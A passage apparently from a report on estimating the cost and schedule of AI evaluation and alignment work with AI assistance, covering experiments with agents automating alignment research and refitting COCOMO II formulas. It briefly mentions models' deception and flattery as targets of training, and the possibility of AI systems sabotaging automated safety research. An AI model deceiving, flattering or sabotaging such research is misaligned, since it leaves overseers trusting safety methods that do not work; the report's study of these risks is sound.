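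The agents were cheap by the hour but not in total. Two people working seven eight-hour days at an illustrative rate of $100 an hour would cost $11,200, excluding their computing. The agents cost $18,000, excluding the staff who set up the experiment, but they achieved a much better score.

The agents' best method did not score that high on every task. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that it scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. According to The Decoder, the gains disappeared in production. A funder who priced alignment research at $18,000 per solved problem would leave out the work of finding a method that succeeds in production.

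In a later experiment that covered more problems, agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the comparison favoured the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and had to propose a method without testing and revising it.

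Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, one of them about the personas that language models adopt. For each paper, the agents had six days, $3,000 for model fees and separate funds for computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

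The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with only logistical help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets, gave up on the ambitious ideas within ten hours, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped.

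The test was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. A repeat of one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had similar problems, but newer models may do better. Nine of the 11 researchers' collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen.

Without a reliable score, people have to check the research themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident in a method that doesn't work. Checking 800 agent-hours of work would cost $8,000 if a person spent one hour on every ten agent-hours and was paid $100 an hour. That would add 44% to the $18,000, and the person might still miss the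 errors.

### The limit on savings

Staff labour makes up $882,000 of the example suite's $1.03 million, and baselines make up the other $144,000. If AI changes only the staff hours, then

total = $144,000 + $882,000 × (staff hours with AI ÷ staff hours without AI).

The table applies the results for programmers to all staff labour, including task writing. This is a rough assumption, and all the figures are illustrative.

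| Effect of AI on staff | Total cost | Baselines' share |
|---|---|---|
| Work takes 19% longer | $1.19 million | 12% |
| No effect | $1.03 million | 14% |
| Work takes 18% less time | $867,000 | 17% |
| Each person produces 30% more | $822,000 | 18% |
| Each person produces 46% more | $748,000 | 19% |
| Staff labour halves | $585,000 | 25% |
| Staff labour costs nothing | $144,000 | 100% |

Halving staff labour therefore saves 43% of the total, but only 31% if the baselines cost $562,000, the high value in the risk range.

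Halving staff time would be difficult. If a quarter of it goes on review that AI can't shorten, the rest of the work would have to go three times as fast.

The AI itself would be a small expense at recent prices. At He and colleagues' company, spending on the main coding tool reached $856 per developer per month. Halving the example suite's staff time would leave about 29 person-months, so the tool would add about $25,000 at that rate. But the rate had risen twentyfold in nine months, from $42, so it would be a poor basis for a budget a year ahead.

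The schedule shrinks less than the cost. In COCOMO II's second equation, halving the effort for the suite's software shortens its development only from 11.6 months to 9.3, or by 20%. That equation describes human teams, and AI agents may need less coordination, but several other parts of the work would take as long as before:

- An 80-hour baseline still takes a person 80 hours. If the baseline has to show what people can do without AI, recruitment may also get harder, since many programmers no longer want to work that way.
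- A laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' takes eight weeks because participants need that time to attend their sessions. AI could help to plan it and analyse the results.
- Outside testers have to wait until a developer gives them access to a model.
- Somebody has to decide whether to trust the results, and if AI produces more of them, there is more to check.

If such waits take up six months of a 12-month plan, doubling the speed of everything else saves three months.

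### Refitting the formulas

COCOMO II's constants come from projects that finished before AI assistants existed. A team that uses AI will probably need less effort than the formula predicts, but a single discount for AI won't correct the estimate, because the tools also change the number of lines of code, which the formula uses to measure size. If an assistant writes 20,000 lines where a person would have written 10,000, the estimate rises from 37 person-months to 79, even though the software does no more. An estimator should either count the lines that people would have written or measure size by what the software does.

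A team could adapt two methods from the COCOMO II manual. It could estimate the work that AI does separately from the work that people still do, as the manual does for automatically translated code. It could also refit the constant A to its own recent projects. This requires only the actual hours under its current way of working, which are much easier to record than the time AI saved. METR's second trial couldn't establish that saving even with more than 800 tasks, so a team with 40 tasks is unlikely to be able to measure it.

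New constants also go out of date quickly. In He and colleagues' data, three months after a developer adopted AI, output was 1.51 times its earlier level, and after nine months it was 1.99 times that level. If pull requests are a fair measure of output, a constant fitted at three months would overestimate effort by about 32% at nine months.

Fitting the constant A to only recent projects keeps it current but leaves very little data. Suppose the builders of the example suite used AI on only the latest two of their five recorded software projects, and those two took 40% and 50% of the effort COCOMO II predicted. Refitting A to those two gives a software estimate of about $250,000, compared with $306,000 from all five, but two projects are fewer than the manual recommends.

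For each project, the team should record the date, the AI tools used and their cost, and log writing hours separately from review hours. In the evaluation formula proposed earlier, AI is likely to reduce a, the effort of creating a task. It is likely to reduce c, the staff time for checking each attempt, only if the team lets AI read some of the records in place of staff.

Until the team has enough recent projects, it can follow Minkiewicz's advice to give a range and include the effect of AI in its risk simulation. Suppose staff hours with AI are most likely to be 75% of the old figure, but could be from 50% to 120%. With a triangular distribution, the mean is 82%, so the example suite would cost about $864,000 before allowing for other risks.
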